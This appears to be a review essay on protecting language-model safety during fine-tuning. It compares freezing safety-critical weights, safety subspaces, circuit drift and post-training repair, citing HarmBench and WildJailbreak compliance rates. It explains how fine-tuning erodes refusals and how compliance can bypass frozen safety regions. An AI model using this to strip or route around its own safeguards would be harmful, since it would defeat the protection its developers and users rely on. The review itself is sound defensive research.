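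The choice of weights mattered far more here than in the work of Habbati and colleagues, whose masks covered half of an image classifier. Mask size probably explains part of the difference, since random masks did better when enlarged to 5 per cent. The short training also favours high-scoring weights, because each step moves all the selected weights by roughly similar amounts, so those with larger gradients change the behaviour sooner. A random mask might do as well with more steps.

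The other edit is meant to preserve safety while the model learns something new. Qi and colleagues describe it as freezing the safety-critical weights, but in the experiments they trained only the lowest-scoring 10 per cent and froze the remaining 90. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after training on maths problems:

| Weights trained | Maths accuracy (%) | HarmBench requests carried out (%) | WildJailbreak requests carried out (%) |
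|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 15.0 | 30.5 |
| Random 10% | 77.8 | 26.1 | 47.1 |
| RSN-Tune, 10% | 77.5 | 24.6 | 45.3 |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 78.0 | 15.6 | 32.3 |

The pattern was the same for three models and three tasks (maths, sorting news stories and answering medical questions). Training the lowest-scoring weights raised the harmfulness figures by 0.1 to 1.1 points on HarmBench and 1.7 to 2.0 on WildJailbreak, so the abstract's claim of a loss within 1 per cent slightly understates it. Training random weights raised the figures by about 9 to 11 points on HarmBench and 15 to 18 on WildJailbreak.

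This is good evidence that the bottom of the ranking is useful. The random mask was the same size, and the model learned the task equally well with it, so the benefit did not come from training fewer weights or from learning less. The comparison with RSN-Tune is less informative because Qi and colleagues' version, as they describe it, trains a set of safety-related weights on the new task, which is nearly the opposite of protecting them.

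The results don't show that freezing the top 1 per cent of weights would be enough, because the weights between the top 1 per cent and the bottom 10 per cent were frozen too and may account for most of the protection. The lowest-scoring weights may also sit in layers that have little to do with refusal, in which case freezing whole layers might work just as well. Because only complete compliance counted as harmful, the figures don't capture replies that gave partial help.

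### Conflicting results on freezing

Li and colleagues point out that studies disagree about whether freezing a safety region works. As evidence that it does, they cite the 2025 studies that introduced SafeLayer and SafeNeuron, two of the methods they tested, neither of which ranks by gradients. SafeLayer comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, and SafeNeuron from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

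Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that freezing even a large share of the weights that scored highest for safety did not reliably preserve refusals during further training.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the best-known result from Zhao and colleagues comes from RSN-Tune, which prepares the model before fine-tuning rather than freezing weights. RSN-Tune trains the model on refusals but changes only safety neurons that are not also "foundation neurons", which ordinary tasks rely on and training on those tasks tends to alter. This is meant to strengthen refusal in weights that later training will probably not change.

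After training on maths problems, the prepared Llama 2 model had a harmful score of 26.0 per cent, compared with 41.0 for the ordinary one. For a Mistral model, the figures were 41.0 and 79.0. The preparation helped considerably, but both prepared models still answered many harmful requests.

### Why freezing might fail

One possible reason freezing fails is that the frozen region was incomplete. This is plausible because safety regions are unstable, and it is consistent with the success of Qi and colleagues, who froze nine tenths of the model. But if freezing a large share of the high-scoring weights still fails, a few missed borderline weights cannot be the whole explanation. The missed weights would have to be numerous or rank far lower in importance.

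Another possibility is that training creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Wei and colleagues suggest this, and Li and colleagues make a similar suggestion. Freezing can then fail even if the mask contains every weight behind refusal. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is stronger than its compliance signal, and the two start at 2 and 1. If training on helpful answers raises the compliance signal to 3, the model complies, although the refusal signal is still 2 and none of its weights has changed. A refusal score computed before training may not rank the weights that later strengthen compliance highly.

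Researchers could tell these failures apart with activation patching. They would run the fine-tuned model on a harmful request, but replace the frozen region's inputs with those it received before fine-tuning. If the model then refused, fine-tuning had changed those inputs, and freezing more weights might have prevented the change. If the model still complied, the cause would be a route around the region or a change in later layers.

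Differences in training data could also explain the conflict. Wei and colleagues got their negative result with ordinary instructions rather than harmful examples, but those instructions covered many kinds of request, each followed by a helpful answer. Training on them may have taught the model to comply more broadly than training on maths problems or news stories does. The studies also used different models and different scores. Repeating Qi and colleagues' edit on general instructions, and again with only the highest-scoring weights frozen, would show which of these differences matters.

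### Whether safety has a part of the model to itself

Freezing is most attractive if the weights that keep a model safe do little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a separation in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They searched for directions instead of individual weights. A direction is a pattern of change across many weights, such as raising one while lowering another. A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations.

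They took the difference between each model's weights before and after safety training, and used a standard decomposition to find the directions that account for most of it. These directions were the candidates for a safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safe models on maths problems or on harmful answers, kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along the candidate directions, and compared the results with those for random directions.

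The candidate directions carried the same share of the harmful training as of the maths training, whereas directions specific to safety should have carried more of the harmful training. Changes along the candidates tended to have more effect than changes along random directions, both in increasing harm and in improving maths. The difference was sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, the smallest Llama model had a harmful score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two kinds of random direction.

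Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to repair a model trained on data that was one-fifth harmful by removing the part of the weight change that lay along the candidate directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster.

They also compared the main directions of the different changes, in case they had picked the wrong candidates. The overlap between safety and harmful training was never the largest, although the two push the same behaviour in opposite directions. In the models that had received only safety training, maths training overlapped with safety training more than harmful training did.

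These results count against defences that filter a model's changes by direction, but they don't rule out a useful mask. The candidate directions came from differences between weights, not from gradients, and the projections treat each grid's columns alike, so they cannot represent a mask of scattered single weights. The results do suggest that protecting safety will often limit learning, because safety and learning share the most effective directions. Qi and colleagues found no such limit, perhaps because their tasks were easy enough to learn with almost any tenth of the weights. A harder task might need the shared directions.

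### Whether locations found before training still hold

A mask computed before fine-tuning describes the original model, but it has to protect the model throughout training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how quickly the locations marked in this way go out of date. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing the right pronoun, and repeatedly searched for the circuit behind each task. The circuits' components were individual weight matrices, with a separate set for each attention head. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up how much the effect of each connection between components had changed.

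The circuits changed even on examples that Mistral had answered correctly from the start, where the attention parts changed about as much as on the full datasets. Attention parts changed more than feed-forward parts, which Chen and colleagues interpret as skills shifting more readily than stored facts. Some of that gap may arise because the measure is a sum and attention has far more components. Some of the change may also be noise, since the rankings of attention connections in circuits computed from two samples of the same task correlated at only about 0.45 to 0.85.

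If the pattern holds for safety, it weakens the case for freezing. Zhao and colleagues found most of their safety neurons in attention (77 per cent for Llama 2), so a safety mask might go out of date faster than a mask for facts. Nobody has tested this for refusal.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the old locations were good places to train. Training only the 800 components that the search had picked for arithmetic gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but 800 random components, with the same balance of attention and feed-forward components, did about as well. Location mattered slightly more when they made the model forget biology knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, forgetting reached 0.736 with the located components, 0.716 with random ones and 0.685 with all the weights. For a simple pattern-copying skill, the located and random components scored 0.955 and 0.952. The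 0.02 difference in forgetting, on one dataset, is weak evidence for their view that localization appears to work because researchers mostly test it on facts.

These experiments trained the located parts and froze everything else, which is the reverse of freezing a safety region. They matter for safety edits mainly because they show that localization results can become inaccurate during the training they are meant to guide.

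One of the study's findings favours gradients. The circuits that Chen and colleagues identified by attribution patching moved less during training than those identified by either of two other search methods.

| Search method | Circuit movement, arithmetic | Accuracy, arithmetic | Circuit movement, pronouns | Accuracy, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.27 | 0.73 | 3.27 | 0.91 |
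| Removing connections one at a time | 1.42 | 0.71 | 4.66 | 0.88 |
| Learned mask | 1.55 | 0.74 | 3.69 | 0.84 |

WAGLE, which also uses gradients, had a similarly low figure of 1.31 on arithmetic. The suggested reason is that training follows gradients, so a gradient score is more likely to pick parts that training is about to use. The advantage is clearer in movement than in accuracy, as the learned mask was slightly more accurate on arithmetic.

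The same reasoning suggests that a better score for freezing would multiply a weight's safety gradient by how far the new task is likely to move it. The gradient shows which weights could do damage if they moved, but not which ones the new task will move. A weight with a safety gradient of 5 that moves by 0.001 changes the safety measure by about 0.005, while one with a gradient of 1 that moves by 0.02 changes it by about 0.02. Ranking by safety gradient alone would protect the first weight before the second, even though the second changes the safety measure more. The σ in Expected Safety Impact is a rough guess at this movement, made without seeing the new task.

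A developer who has the new task's data can do better by running the training once to see which weights change. Chen and colleagues tried something similar for arithmetic. They fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the result, then went back to the original model and trained only those parts. This required training twice, but accuracy was higher than with the locations found before fine-tuning, both on arithmetic and on the task the model was meant to retain.

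Repairing weights after fine-tuning has the same advantage, because by then the developer knows how far each weight moved. Li and colleagues cite NLSR, one of the methods whose regions they found unstable, as evidence that repairing damaged safety weights can restore safety and keep the new task's accuracy. Elastic weight consolidation's formula, ½ × F × d², could guide such a repair. With d set to each weight's actual movement, it estimates how much of the damage that weight caused. The developer could return the weights with the highest estimates to their old values in batches, checking both refusals and the new task after each batch. The formula would still miss a damaged weight if F were underestimated, but the developer would see that refusals had not recovered and could keep looking.
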